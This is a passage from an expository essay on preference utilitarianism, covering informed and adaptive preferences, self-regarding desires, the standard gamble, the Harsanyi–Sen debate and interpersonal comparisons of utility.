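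Rosati's second objection is that no single adviser could appreciate all the lives a person might lead. Choosing between a life of sympathetic attention to others and a life of resolute obtuseness means deciding which sensibilities to develop and which to stifle, whereas choosing liquorice ice cream over peach doesn't change the taster. Ordinary people can fully appreciate either of these lives only if they are already a certain sort of person. An adviser able to appreciate both would have to be so changeable that it had no personality of its own on which to base a preference between them.

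Norlin thinks Rosati shows that such an adviser is hard to imagine, but not impossible. He also points out that her objections apply only to theories that require a person to know everything about her options. A theory could instead require her to know everything she is capable of knowing. Rosati herself uses a weaker standard when she says that a person's good must connect with what that person cares about. Under this standard, the person should be free of emotional distress and aware of the available information.

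In *Against utilitarianism*, a summary of the dispute, the online writer Gwern argues that Sobel asks too much by requiring an adviser who never makes a mistake, since any moral theory would fail if the people applying it had to be infallible. One reader replied that if equally well-informed versions of Lena would disagree, the two lives may be incomparable for her.

With these replies, the correction works for Ahmed and Ron, who each lack one fact and whose aims stay the same when they learn it. The replies help less with Lena, because the weaker standard doesn't specify how much she should find out before she chooses, and what she learns may change what she cares about. If her two lives are incomparable, the theory can't assign her a number, just as it couldn't for the person who couldn't rank the pyramids and the panda. So a person's own preferences can settle what is good for her when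 new information only helps her pursue aims she already has. When it would change her aims, the theory also needs a way to choose which version of her to consult, and her preferences can't settle that because the versions disagree.

### Wanting only what one can get

People form adaptive preferences, as the social theorist Jon Elster called them, by adjusting their wants to what they can have. Writing in the collection by Sen and Williams, he illustrated them with the fable of the fox who can't reach the grapes and decides that they are sour. If only preferences count, keeping the grapes from the fox does him no harm, because he doesn't want them. But he stopped wanting them because he couldn't have them, so it seems wrong to use his indifference to justify keeping them from him.

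Full information corrects only one version of this. Suppose a man fails to get a promotion he badly wanted. He may tell himself that his superiors fear his ability, which is a mistake about the facts, or that the job wasn't worth having, which is a change in what he values. Learning the truth about his superiors would correct the first but might not change the second.

Elster objected to preferences shaped by an unconscious process that relieves frustration, not to every preference that happens to fit a person's circumstances. Someone who deliberately trains himself to want what he can have, as the Stoics recommended, may still have autonomous wants, roughly meaning wants that are his own. He usually learns to think better of what he has, unlike the fox in the fable, who thinks worse of the grapes he can't reach.

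Changing a preference through learning differs from merely adapting to circumstances. Suppose a farm labourer is reluctant to move to the city but comes to prefer it after he arrives. If he would go back to his old preference on returning to the country, he has probably just adapted to each place. If he would still prefer the city, he may have learned something about it. Elster took a lasting change as a useful but uncertain sign of learning, since an addiction may also outlast the circumstances that produced it.

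He also tentatively suggested a formal condition, that a person's preferences are autonomous only if she never strictly prefers *x* to *y* when one set of options is available and *y* to *x* when another is. A fox who gives up on grapes may stop caring about the difference between raspberries and strawberries, but he has no reason to reverse his ranking of them. To apply the condition, an observer has to know what someone preferred before and after her options changed. It therefore can't help with people who have had few options all their lives, whose adaptation seems most worrying.

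When people's options improve, they may become less satisfied. A study of American soldiers in the Second World War found more frustration about promotion in the services where promotion was more likely. The sociologist Robert Merton thought the good chances had made soldiers expect too much. Elster suggested another explanation, that soldiers who see a real prospect of promotion stop telling themselves they don't want it.

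Elster used the Industrial Revolution to argue that changes in what people want create a problem for utilitarians. Suppose people's total utility was 100 before it, when they had little and wanted little. Afterwards they had more but wanted much more, so the total fell to 80. Given their new wants, returning to the old life would lower it to 40. A utilitarian who uses only rankings gets no answer, since people prefer the old life by their old preferences and the new life by their new ones. A utilitarian who adds up cardinal utilities must say that industrialisation was a change for the worse, because it lowered the total from 100 to 80.

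Elster found this unacceptable, because he didn't believe that the smallest loss of satisfaction always outweighs the largest gain in autonomy. A utilitarian could reply that some of the frustration came from unrealistic expectations and should be discounted as a mistake. Elster admitted that this left a gap in his argument. But if he is right about the frustration that remains, autonomy is good for people beyond how much it helps satisfy their preferences.

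### People who have learned to want little

In their introduction, Sen and Williams say that someone under a severely oppressive regime may lack the courage even to desire freedom. Sen later gave more examples in *On Ethics and Economics* (1987), including the hopeless beggar, the landless labourer and the dominated housewife. People in such positions often limit their desires to what seems realistic and take pleasure in small mercies, so a measure based on what they want will understate their deprivation.

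The philosopher Martha Nussbaum described several women in India in *Women and Human Development* (2000). One of them, Vasanti, stayed for years in an abusive marriage, which she found painful but thought of as part of a woman's lot. Another, Jayamma, carried bricks at a kiln for decades while men moved on to better-paid work, and did not protest. Some women in a dry region of Andhra Pradesh had no reliable supply of clean water, and did not regard their living conditions as unhealthy until a government programme taught them more about health. The programme could correct these women's mistake with information, whereas Jayamma already knew that men were getting the better jobs.

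But Jayamma's failure to protest doesn't show that she preferred the lower wage. Someone can be resigned to low pay and still prefer higher pay. If asked to choose, she might well have picked the higher wage, and preference utilitarianism would then have recommended it. Her resignation creates a subtler problem for the theory, because if she has taught herself not to mind the difference much, her preference for better pay will be weak and will add little to the total.

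The theory faces a more serious problem when someone would turn down an apparently better option even if she could have it. Nussbaum proposes a list of central capabilities that governments should secure for everyone, such as being able to live in good health and to be safe from violence. People may choose not to use these capabilities, but governments owe them the opportunity even if they have never asked for it. On this view, a person's own preferences no longer determine what she should be able to do.

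Critics think that discounting deprived people's preferences can be disrespectful. In "Minds of Their Own" (2002), Uma Narayan discusses women in a Sufi community in Delhi who live in partial seclusion and wear the veil. They see the drawbacks as well as the benefits, and they bargain within limits they didn't choose. In Narayan's view, an outsider who treats them as dupes overlooks how much judgement goes into their choices. Elizabeth Barnes makes a related point about disabled people who say they wouldn't want to be without their disability. She argues that people who dismiss this as mere adaptation have usually assumed from the start that being disabled is worse.

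Barnes's point that adapting to circumstances doesn't by itself make a preference wrong applies more widely, since people also adapt to climates, careers and marriages, and often end up content for good reasons. An evaluator who shows that a woman's preference is adaptive has a reason to be cautious about it, but still doesn't know what she would have preferred otherwise. If he assumes that she would have wanted whatever he thinks is good for her, he replaces her view with his own.

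A government could discount a woman's preference as a poor guide to her good and still leave the decision to her. Harsanyi allowed coercion to protect people from themselves only when the damage would be "utterly intolerable", though he thought anyone was free to refuse an alcoholic another drink. Discounting preferences without coercion answers much of the worry about coercion, but it doesn't fully answer the complaint about disrespect, because planners who add up everyone's preferences would still be leaving hers out of decisions about her own life.

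One could instead give her more options and ask her again. Elster thought that social choices could rest on preferences people had formed by trying the alternatives, as long as the preferences were their own and not those of "some superior body". A woman who has kept her own wages for a year and still wants her husband to manage them has given much stronger evidence than one who has never had the chance. But people who spent every second year in the countryside to compare it properly with the city would, he noted, be better informed but have "less substance as persons". Still, with this remedy the person herself judges whether the change was good for her, which Nussbaum's list doesn't require.

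### A stranger on a train

Someone can be well informed, have plenty of options and still want things that have little to do with her own life. The British philosopher Derek Parfit gave the standard example in *Reasons and Persons* (1984). A woman meets a stranger who seems to have a fatal disease, and comes to want very much for him to recover. They never meet again, and he is later cured without her knowing. Her desire has come true, but it is hard to believe that her own life has gone any better.

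The traveller hasn't made a mistake about the facts, so full information wouldn't solve the problem. Greaves and Lederman treat the case as one of the standard objections to the simplest preference theory, along with charitable giving, which people do for others' good. The usual remedy is to count only self-regarding preferences when judging how well someone's life is going.

Harsanyi wasn't sure that a person's utility function needed this restriction, because he thought a sensible person would give desires about the distant future or remote parts of the universe such low priority that they would hardly affect her utility. That may be true of many people, but Parfit's traveller has a strong desire. Other people leave most of their money to distant causes, and Harsanyi couldn't call them less than sensible without judging their aims, which he had refused to do in Peter's case. He did want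 to exclude such desires from the social total, along with what Dworkin called external preferences.

The philosopher Mark Overvold argued that if a person's good consists in satisfying all her informed preferences, nobody could knowingly and willingly sacrifice her own good. Suppose a father gives his life to save his daughter. He knows the facts, thinks clearly and ranks her survival above his own. His utility is 10 if she lives and he dies, and 2 if he lives and she dies. On this view he gains 8 by dying, and anyone else who knowingly does what she most prefers gains too. That can't be right, since we admire such a father for giving up so much.

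Overvold proposed counting only a person's desires for states of affairs that couldn't obtain at a given time unless the person existed then. The father's desire to go on living counts, because its fulfilment requires him to exist, but his desire that his daughter survive doesn't, since she can survive without him. He therefore loses almost everything by saving her, which is the right result. The restriction also excludes the traveller's desire for the stranger's recovery.

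Overvold's restriction doesn't always pick out the right desires. Suppose the father also wants to be the one who saves his daughter. He can't satisfy that desire without existing, so it counts, and if it is strong enough, his death might again count as good for him. The restriction also excludes some desires that seem closely connected with a person's own good. A mother's desire that her children flourish doesn't count, because they could flourish without her. Yet many people think her life goes better if the children she has spent twenty years raising do well. An author's desire that people read her books after her death doesn't count either. In a note to his 2009 paper, Sobel says that it has proved difficult to work out exactly which desires bear on a person's well-being.

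It is hard to draw this line using only the person's preferences. The father prefers that his daughter live, and he may feel no need to divide his reasons into those that concern him and those that concern her. We could ask him what he would prefer purely for his own sake, but to answer he would need some idea of what is good for him, which his preferences were supposed to determine. Once somebody has drawn the line, we can still use his preferences to determine how good the options on his side of it are for him.

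A preference utilitarian might avoid the problem by no longer claiming to add up how well people's lives go. Sobel (1998), in *Well-Being as the Object of Moral Consideration*, notes that consequentialists have typically wanted to promote people's well-being, but asks whether this is plausible. If the theory just counts what people want, the father's preference can count in full even though he loses by it. But then the traveller's wish would count too, and a sick man who had talked to ten sympathetic passengers would have a stronger claim to treatment than an equally sick man who had travelled alone.

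## Measuring how strongly one person prefers something

Once the council has decided which of a resident's preferences to count, it also has to consider how strong they are. Greaves and Lederman show that judging outcomes by the number of preferences they satisfy gives the wrong answer even for one person. Suppose someone strongly wants a good job and would quite like a new bicycle. Getting only the job satisfies one desire, and so does getting only the bicycle, so a count treats the two outcomes as equally good for her. Using the percentage of her desires that are satisfied gives the same wrong answer.

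A ranking corrects this mistake, because it records that she prefers having only the job to having only the bicycle. The strength of her preference matters only when outcomes are uncertain or other people want something else. Suppose three residents would mildly like a flower bed at the entrance to the vacant plot, and two who use wheelchairs desperately want a ramp there. A head count favours the flower bed by three to two, however badly the two want the ramp.

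### Does a stronger desire deserve more weight?

The strength of a preference seems to matter most clearly with pain. Parfit (1984), in *What Makes Someone's Life Go Best*, an appendix to *Reasons and Persons*, holds that a pain is worse the more the person wants to be rid of it. He notes that after taking certain drugs, people report that their sensations feel the same but that they no longer dislike them, and that we would call such drugs effective painkillers. If he is right, a weaker dislike makes a pain less bad even when the sensation hasn't changed.

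With the ramp, though, we may be siding with the two residents because they can't get in without it, not because they want it so much. We can separate need from desire by changing one at a time. Suppose one of the wheelchair users has met so many steps in her life that she no longer much minds being shut out. Her desire has weakened, but most people would think her claim to a ramp is as good as before. Now suppose a stamp collector wants a rare stamp as desperately as the others want the ramp. Few people would think this gives him an equal claim on the council's money. These cases support the position Sen and Williams described, that a thing may have to be wanted to matter, but doesn't matter in proportion to how much people want it.

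A preference utilitarian can reply that the resigned woman might want the ramp badly if she had ever lived in a town with ramps. The collector's case is harder to answer. If he knows the facts and still wants the stamp that much, anyone who discounts his desire is relying on a view about how important stamps are, which preference autonomy rules out. Rejecting his claim therefore requires a standard of importance other than what the person himself wants, and a preference utilitarian who accepts no such standard has to find a way to measure strength.

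### The standard gamble

Suppose Carla has a bad knee. An operation could heal it completely (A), but if it fails she will need crutches for the rest of her life (C). Without the operation, her knee will stay as it is (B). She prefers A to B and B to C. Her surgeon asks what chance of success would persuade her to have the operation. She would have it at 95% and refuse it at 60%, and she settles on 80% as the point where she is indifferent between having it and not.

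Set the utility of A at 1 and the utility of C at 0. The expected utility of the operation is the average of the two, weighted by their chances. Since Carla finds doing nothing exactly as good, it gets the same number:

*u*(B) = 0.8 × *u*(A) + 0.2 × *u*(C) = 0.8 × 1 + 0.2 × 0 = 0.8.

The gap between crutches and a bad knee is therefore 0.8, and the gap between a bad knee and a good one is 0.2. By this measure, Carla's preference for her present knee over crutches is four times as strong as her preference for a good knee over her present one. Researchers call this method the standard gamble, and the result is her von Neumann-Morgenstern utility. The method also works for outcomes better than A. If she is indifferent between a good knee for certain and a gamble with a 50% chance of curing both her knee and her back pain and a 50% chance of crutches, then 1 = 0.5 × *u*(both cured), so curing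 both has a utility of 2.

The calculation assumes that Carla's preferences between gambles follow certain rules, or axioms. Heath (1988), in *Von Neumann/Morgenstern Decision Making and Harsanyi's Theory of Justice*, gives a version based on the work of the economist Jacob Marschak:

- She can put all the options in order, including the gambles.
- If she prefers A to B and B to C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good to her as B.
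- A gamble that will probably give her A is not automatically as good as A for certain. There is always some alternative outcome that would make her care about the difference.
- If she is indifferent between two options, she is still indifferent when each is one prize in a gamble and everything else about the two gambles is the same.

The second rule guarantees that the surgeon can find a number for B, and the fourth lets him use it to value other treatments. Suppose he offers her a treatment with a 50% chance of leaving her knee as it is and a 50% chance of crutches. By the fourth rule, he can replace "knee as it is" with the operation she finds equally good. Her chance of a good knee is then 40% (0.5 × 0.8) and her chance of crutches is 60%, so the treatment's utility is 0.4. This step also assumes that she cares only about the overall chance of each outcome, not how many stages it takes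 to settle the outcome.

Not everyone accepts the second rule. *Complexity of mixed equilibria in Boolean games* (2017) notes that most people prefer £1,000,000 to £999,999, and £999,999 to a kick in the teeth, but that few would give up the £999,999 for a gamble between the million and the kick, however good the odds. This objection is weaker than it looks. If the chance of the kick were one in a billion, the gambler would almost certainly gain a pound, in return for an average loss of a tenth of a penny and a tiny chance of being kicked. People probably take bigger risks when they cross a road to save a pound, so refusing the gamble may only show that they find it hard to take such odds seriously.

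Breaking the fourth rule causes more trouble for measurement. Someone might prefer £3,000 for certain to an 80% chance of £4,000, and also prefer a 20% chance of £4,000 to a 25% chance of £3,000. If getting nothing has a utility of 0 and £4,000 has a utility of 1, her first preference implies that the utility of £3,000 is above 0.8, but her second implies that it is below 0.8, since 0.25 × *u*(£3,000) has to be less than 0.2. Both preferences make sense if she especially likes certainty. Carla's surgeon also asked her to compare a certainty with a gamble, so if Carla especially likes certainty too, 0.8 overstates how much she wants to keep her knee as it is.

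Even when a person follows all the rules, the choice of 0 and 1 as the ends of the scale is arbitrary. *Game Theory (Open Access textbook with 165 solved exercises)* (2015) shows how to convert any von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities to this scale, by subtracting the worst outcome's number from each number and then dividing the results by the best outcome's new number. Ana's 50 for the park, 48 for the library and 30 for the car park become 20, 18 and 0, and then 1, 0.9 and 0. Her other set, 10, 9 and 0, gives the same result. If these are von Neumann-Morgenstern utilities, she is indifferent between the library for certain and a 90% chance of the park with a 10% chance of the car park. But giving everyone's favourite outcome a 1 does not show that everyone wants their favourite equally strongly.

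### Wanting something or being willing to take a risk

Carla may have insisted on 80% partly because she dislikes taking risks with her health. Suppose another method of measuring strength put B at 0.64, with A still at 1 and C at 0, and suppose Carla is cautious and chooses as if she took the square root of each number before averaging. The square root of 0.64 is 0.8, so she would still be indifferent when the chance of success was 80%. She would make the same choice in every gamble as a woman with no special caution whose strength of preference for B was 0.8, so no number of gambles could distinguish the two.

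According to Weymark (2013), in *Harsanyi, John C. (1920–2000)*, nearly all economists in the decade after von Neumann and Morgenstern published their theory in 1944 agreed that the theory's utilities helped to analyse individual choice but had no bearing on social welfare. Harsanyi argued in 1953 that the same utilities could be used for both. Rawls and others objected that these utilities merely reflect attitudes to gambling. Harsanyi replied, in the chapter that Sen and Williams reprinted, that the utilities explain those attitudes in terms of how important the possible gains and losses are to the person.

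One of Harsanyi's examples is a man who pays $5 for a one-in-a-thousand chance of winning $1,000. The prize is only 200 times the price, so he loses money on average. Harsanyi inferred that winning must matter to him at least 1,000 times as much as losing $5. Perhaps he badly needs a car and $1,000 would pay the deposit, while he would hardly notice losing $5.

Harsanyi's other example is a person who risks his life to escape a despotic government that has barred him from university. Suppose the attempt carries a 10% chance of death. If death has a utility of 0 and life with a university education has a utility of 1, the attempt has an expected utility of 0.9. Since he chooses the attempt, his life without the education must have a utility below 0.9. The education is then worth more than 0.1 to him, which is over a ninth of the value of his life without it. Harsanyi saw nothing wrong with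 giving high priority to helping such a person get his education.

Most people are careful with their lives, so a person who risks his life to escape probably has a strong reason. If he also climbs cliffs without a rope at weekends, his escape is much weaker evidence of a strong preference. Harsanyi's correction for careless or overexcited choices might handle the climber's case, but Heath objected that an observer can't apply it without some outside standard.

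The economist Amartya Sen accepted that these utilities help predict choices under uncertainty, but saw "no obligation" to use them in every discussion of welfare. Harsanyi believed he had proved that a rational policymaker must maximise a weighted sum of them, so he dismissed Sen's refusal to call them measures of welfare as a "cumbersome camouflage operation". Greaves quotes this exchange in *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism*. She also quotes a dialogue Sen invented, in which a character standing for Harsanyi asks where any other welfare numbers could come from and Sen's character answers that they come from introspection.

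John Weymark formalized Sen's objection in his 1991 chapter *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi–Sen debate on utilitarianism*. Mongin and Pivato (2018) advise separating the objection from ethical objections to utilitarianism. Someone could accept that 0.8 measures the strength of Carla's preference but deny that strength matters, or the reverse.

The later replies to Sen mostly show what Harsanyi would have to add. Weymark (2005), in *Measurement Theory and the Foundations of Utilitarianism*, examines two of them. He concedes that the first, from John Broome and Mathias Risse, identifies a feature of expected utility theory that he and Sen had ignored, but he finds in it no compelling moral reason for using these particular numbers. The second, from Broome alone, needs direct judgements of strength as well as the axioms. Carla might judge, for example, that going from crutches to her present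 knee is a bigger improvement than going from her present knee to a good one. Fleurbaey and Mongin (2018) start with a ranking of risk-free options and extend it to lotteries in a way that meets Harsanyi's conditions. Because that initial ranking doesn't come from gambles, anyone who bases it on strengths of preference must have measured them some other way.

Greaves defends Harsanyi by arguing that "well-being" had no settled quantitative meaning that his utilities could fail to match. She compares the word to "big". Everyone can tell which of two cubic packages is bigger, but "twice as big" could mean twice the width, twice the area of a side or twice the volume. Whether a package twice as big needs a doorway twice as wide is therefore not a definite question. She tentatively concludes that "well-being" was just as indefinite before the 1940s. People could say which lives were better, but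 "twice as much better" had no fixed meaning. If so, Harsanyi was entitled to choose one, as physicists did for "mass" after relativity theory revealed two quantities that the old word might have referred to.

If Greaves is right, Harsanyi didn't confuse two things, but his choice of scale still affects what a utilitarian should do. Suppose a new treatment was certain to repair Carla's knee, at some cost to another patient. Her gain is 0.2 if B is at 0.8, and 0.36, nearly twice as much, if B is at 0.64. Calling 0.2 her gain in well-being doesn't show that it is the number to compare with the other patient's loss. Harsanyi's examples give some reason to use it, since people usually take bigger risks for things they want more. But the examples support treating risk-taking as evidence of how strongly someone wants something, and he needed it to be an exact measure.

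### Money, time and feelings

The council could instead ask Ana how much she would pay for the park. Suppose she has £2,000 in savings and would pay up to £40. She then inherits £98,000 and would now pay up to £2,000. The park matters no more to her than before, and she would still give up 2% of her savings, but each pound now means less to her. Before her inheritance, Ben could easily have outbid her £40. If he had £100,000 and would have given up only 0.5% of it for the car park, he would have offered £500.

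Greaves and Lederman note that economists who tried to guide policy without comparing people's well-being ended up assuming that an extra dollar makes the same difference to everyone, rich or poor. They find this assumption highly implausible. Money works better for comparing small things that one person wants while her wealth stays the same. If Ana would pay £40 for the park and £20 for a bench, she probably wants the park about twice as much. Large sums are less reliable, because she can't pay more than she has. Before her inheritance she might have given all £2,000 she had to save her sight, but that wouldn't show that she cared only fifty times as much about her sight as about the park.

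Time is more evenly distributed than money, since everyone has 24 hours a day. If Ana spends ten evenings collecting signatures for the park, she has shown that she wants it more than whatever else she could have done with those evenings. But an evening is a much bigger sacrifice for a nurse with two jobs and a baby than for a retired man who enjoys knocking on doors. Effort varies too, since walking a mile to a public meeting is much harder for Carla than for a healthy person. To infer strength of preference from hours or miles, the council would have to know how much each person minded giving the time or making the effort.

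How intensely a person feels a desire can also be a misleading measure of how strongly they prefer something. Harsanyi's heavy smoker, Jack, may feel his craving more intensely than his wish to quit, even though he prefers to quit. Some very strong preferences produce little feeling most of the time. A father whose daughter is healthy may hardly think about her health all day, yet be willing to give up almost anything to protect it.

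Greaves describes a way of measuring happiness without using gambles, related to an idea of the nineteenth-century economist Francis Edgeworth. If people can experience only a limited number of distinct levels of happiness between two states, we can measure the difference by counting the steps. With three levels between a dull evening and a good one, the difference is four steps. Greaves doubts that happiness comes in steps, and the method also assumes that only happiness matters. It would therefore miss what finishing her book gave the woman who chose a hard year of work on it over a pleasant year at the seaside.

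Greaves also considers dividing a life into parts, such as health, housing and food, and assigning numbers to each part so that the totals rank whole lives as the person does. This method doesn't rely on gambles or feelings, but it works only if how much she cares about one part doesn't depend on the others, and it often does. For example, a large garden would matter more to Carla if she could walk around it.

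### A desire that returns every morning

Even perfect measurements of each desire might not show how well someone's life is going. Parfit imagines injecting a person with an addictive drug. From then on she wakes every morning with an extremely strong desire for another injection. The desire is neither pleasant nor painful in itself but becomes very painful if she doesn't satisfy it within an hour. She has all the supplies she needs, so she always satisfies it at once. The injections feel neither good nor bad, and the rest of her life goes on as before.

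She didn't want to become addicted and will always regret it, but only mildly, because the main drawback is having to carry the drug around. Suppose each day's satisfied craving counts as 10, and her lasting wish to be free of the addiction counts as −100 a year. After a year the addiction has added 3,650 − 100 = 3,550 to her total. Parfit calls a theory that adds up desires in this way summative. Such a theory implies that he did her a favour, which is very hard to believe, since she has gained nothing except a series of desires and their satisfaction.

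Parfit favours counting only global preferences, which are about a whole life or a part of one considered as a whole. The addict's global preference is not to be addicted. Her morning cravings don't count separately, because she already took them into account when she formed that preference. The alternative of ignoring any desire that a person would rather not have would exclude too much. Someone in agony would rather not have her desire for the pain to stop, because she would rather not be in pain at all. If the theory ignored that desire, it would imply that agony was not bad for her.

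Parfit gives a second example, without unwanted desires. Someone can have either fifty wonderful years, full of love and achievement, or a far longer life that is always barely worth living, with a few small pleasures each day. If each wonderful year counts as 100 and each dull one as 1, the fifty years total 5,000, and the dull life exceeds that total in its 5,001st year. He doesn't believe the longer life would be better, and expects that he would prefer the fifty years whichever life he had. Someone who would honestly choose the long life has no reason to agree with him, but the global theory implies that the long life would be better for her.

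The standard gamble can also measure the strength of a global preference if the outcomes are whole lives. The addict might put her old life at 1, her addicted life at 0.98 and a life of constant pain at 0. On that scale, addiction has made her life worse by 0.02, however strong her cravings are. If a nurse asked her one morning what she would risk for that day's injection, her answer would imply a figure much higher than 0.02, because she would be in great pain without it. A hospital therefore has a strong reason to give her the drug once she is addicted, but nobody has a reason to make her an addict, because she ranks her old life higher.

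Global preferences can still depend on which life a person ends up living. Parfit imagines staying at home to read *King Lear* and being glad he didn't go to a party, though he would also have been glad to have gone. He suggests comparing how glad he would be in each case. By this test, staying in is better for him if he would be very glad to have stayed in but only mildly glad to have gone out.

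Heathwood, in *An Opinionated Guide to "What Makes Someone's Life Go Best"*, describes a case in which this comparison is less convincing. An eccentric billionaire offers someone a new city, new friends and a new career, none of which appeals to her, along with a pill that will gradually make her want all of them and stop missing her old life. Her old life is good but has disappointments, so she would probably be more satisfied with the new one once the pill had worked. Heathwood favours judging each life by the desires she would have while living it, but he recognises that the case may tempt people to go by what she wants now. The addict's case doesn't raise this difficulty, because in either life she would prefer not to be addicted.

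## Comparing strength between people

Carla's gambles can show that one of her gains is four times as large as another, but not whether either is larger than somebody else's. Suppose Ann, Ben and Cal are choosing between two walking routes. Ann rates route X at 10 and route Y at 0. Ben rates Y at 6 and Cal rates it at 3, and both rate X at 0. X wins by 10 points to 9. But the scale of Ann's numbers is arbitrary, and halving them makes Y win by 9 to 5, though nobody's preferences have changed.

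The club can't avoid the problem by refusing to compare preferences. If all three members preferred X, it could call X better without deciding whose preference was strongest, but most collective decisions favour some people over others. Greaves and Lederman distinguish comparisons of level (whether Ann is better off on route X than Ben is) from comparisons of units (whether Ann gains more from X than Ben loses). A utilitarian choosing between the routes needs only comparisons of units. Adding 100 to both of Ann's numbers raises both totals by 100, so X still wins, 110 to 109, whereas halving her numbers changes the winner.

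### Robbins's objection and Harsanyi's reply

The British economist Lionel Robbins argued in *An Essay on the Nature and Significance of Economic Science* (1932) that comparisons of satisfaction between people have no scientific basis. Ben can observe what Ann chooses and hear what she says, but he can't observe her satisfaction to compare it with his own. Robbins accepted that people constantly make these comparisons, but he argued that when two people disagree about one, no observation can settle the matter. In 1938 he recalled a story about an official who explained Bentham's principles to a high-caste Brahmin. The Brahmin replied that he was ten times as capable of happiness as an untouchable. Robbins had no sympathy with this view, but he didn't think he could refute it scientifically.

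Harsanyi replied that people are similar enough to make comparison reasonable. In the essay that Sen and Williams reprinted, he proposed that once Ben has allowed for his differences from Ann, such as taste and education, he may assume that her basic reactions are much like his. Harsanyi admitted that nobody can prove this by observation. But nobody can prove that other people have feelings that way either, and we don't usually doubt that they do.

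Harsanyi later added that people's preferences vary a good deal but their basic desires are "remarkably similar", because they share biological and psychological needs. Psychologists don't know enough to calculate Ann's satisfaction from general laws, so Ben should imagine being in her position with her attitudes. He should set aside his own attitudes as far as he can, much as a conservative historian can try to write fairly about radicals. Harsanyi expected different people who did this to reach similar conclusions most of the time.

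This is a good reply where the difference is large. In an example from Greaves and Lederman, Donald gives $5 to a charity that provides a child with a mosquito net. He surely loses much less than the child can expect to gain, and anyone who denied this would have to suppose an enormous difference between their minds, for which there is no evidence. The Brahmin has no evidence for his claim either. But the walking club can't use human similarity to decide between 10 and 5 for Ann, since people plainly differ by a factor of two in how much they care about a walk.

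### Preferences about being someone else

Imagining being in another person's position suggests a way to base comparisons between people on preferences themselves. In an example from Greaves and Lederman, Makena prefers meat to fish and Laurence prefers fish to meat. Each may also prefer being Makena, with Makena's tastes, eating meat, to being Laurence, with Laurence's tastes, eating fish, or the reverse. Philosophers call these extended preferences. Nobody can act on such a preference, but we understand the claim that John would rather be Queen Victoria than Spartacus, and a sick man can prefer being well even if nothing will cure him.

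To see how extended preferences could put Ann and Ben on one scale, suppose an outsider, Dina, considers two gambles. In one, she has an equal chance of being Ann or Ben when the club takes route X. In the other, she has the same chances, but the club takes route Y. Write *v*(Ann, X) for Dina's utility for being Ann, with Ann's tastes, on route X. If she follows the rules behind the standard gamble, she prefers the first gamble when

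½*v*(Ann, X) + ½*v*(Ben, X) > ½*v*(Ann, Y) + ½*v*(Ben, Y),

which is the same as

*v*(Ann, X) − *v*(Ann, Y) > *v*(Ben, Y) − *v*(Ben, X).

By choosing between the gambles, Dina shows whether she thinks Ann's gain from X is larger than Ben's loss. If everyone would choose as she does, the club has its common scale. Harsanyi believed that people's extended preferences would agree if they were fully informed and set their own attitudes aside. Greaves and Lederman think this is false, at least if being informed and rational means only knowing the facts and being consistent. A scholar and a pleasure-seeker could know everything about the lives of Socrates and a contented fool and still disagree about which life they would rather live.

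When people's extended preferences differ, someone has to combine them into a single ranking. In *Aggregating extended preferences*, Greaves and Lederman (2016) examine a rule proposed by the legal scholar Matthew Adler, under which one life is at least as good as another only if everybody's extended preferences rank it at least as high. Any country probably has at least one rational, well-informed person who regards education as a misfortune. That one person would prevent the rule from ranking an educated life above an otherwise similar uneducated one. The same would happen with health, wealth and pleasure, so the rule could compare hardly any two people's lives.

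They then prove that many other rules do no better. Suppose a rule meets these conditions:

- If everyone prefers one life to another, the rule ranks it higher.
- If the rule ranks one life above a second and the second above a third, it ranks the first above the third.
- The rule gives nobody special treatment because of who they are.
- How it ranks two lives depends only on how people rank those two, and not on where they place any others.
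- It works for a wide variety of extended preferences.

Every person then has a veto. If anyone prefers one life to another, the rule can't rank the second above the first. The proof adapts Arrow's impossibility theorem about collective rankings, but it doesn't require the rule to rank every pair of lives. Using utilities in place of rankings doesn't remove the veto, as long as the fourth condition stays and each person's scale remains arbitrary. Adler (2016), in *Aggregating Moral Preferences*, reaches a similar result about ideal advisers who disagree about morality. Under conditions much like these, only a unanimity rule can combine their views.

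Greaves and Lederman advise anyone who wants to keep extended preferences to give up the fourth condition. One rule without it awards each life points according to its place in each person's ranking. But if a place in a ranking can measure how good something is, the club could score routes directly from people's ordinary preferences, without asking who would rather be whom. Greaves and Lederman find it more promising to look for the overall ranking that conflicts least with everyone's individual rankings, ideally in a version that uses utilities, though nobody has worked out such a version in detail.

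They doubt that extended preferences can succeed in any case. If Laurence's preferences about being Makena count, they might help to make fish better for her than meat, even though she prefers meat. But on a preference theory, Makena's own preferences are supposed to determine which is better for her.

### The smallest difference a person can notice

Edgeworth proposed a different unit in 1881, the smallest increase in pleasure that a person can notice, and took it as self-evident that these increases are equal for everyone. In the preference version, the just-noticeable difference is the smallest difference in utility that makes someone prefer one option to another. *Weighted Utilitarianism, Edgeworth, and the Market* (Argenziano and Gilboa, 2016) therefore divides each person's utility by her own just-noticeable difference.

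Suppose Ann has no preference between options less than 2 apart on her scale, while for Ben and Cal the threshold is 1. Dividing by these thresholds gives X 10/2 = 5 and Y 6/1 + 3/1 = 9. Halving Ann's numbers also halves her threshold, so X still gets 5/1 = 5, and the arbitrary choice of scale no longer affects the result.

Ng and Singer (1981), in *An Argument for Utilitarianism*, tried to show that one person's step should count the same as another's by deriving this from a principle that people who aren't utilitarians might accept. Under this principle, which they called Weak Majority Preference, *x* is better than *y* if at least half of a community prefers *x* to *y* and nobody prefers *y* to *x*.

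The principle sounds harmless, but people who lose too little to notice don't prefer *y*, so their losses can't block the change. Take four people, and suppose a change raises two of them by just enough to notice and lowers the other two by slightly less than that. By the principle, this is an improvement. Reversing the sizes makes it a change for the worse. If social value varies smoothly, then raising two people by one step and lowering the other two by one step must leave it the same. Now make two such changes in a row:

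| | Person 1 | Person 2 | Person 3 | Person 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| First change | +1 | +1 | −1 | −1 |
| Second change | +1 | −1 | +1 | −1 |
| Result | +2 | 0 | 0 | −2 |

Neither change affects social value, so taking two steps from person 4 and giving them to person 1 doesn't affect it either. The same argument works for any pair of people. Everyone's steps therefore count equally, and social value depends on their sum.

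The economists Rossella Argenziano and Itzhak Gilboa objected that a principle that counts people comes close to assuming that we should add up utilities. They also pointed out that it allows society to take a cent from one person to benefit another, provided the loser doesn't notice, which feels like deception. Ng replied that most voting methods count people without being utilitarian, and that such a transfer is desirable if it has no hidden harms. He added that the principle doesn't directly support taking a cent from each of a thousand people to make one person rich, because far fewer than half would gain.

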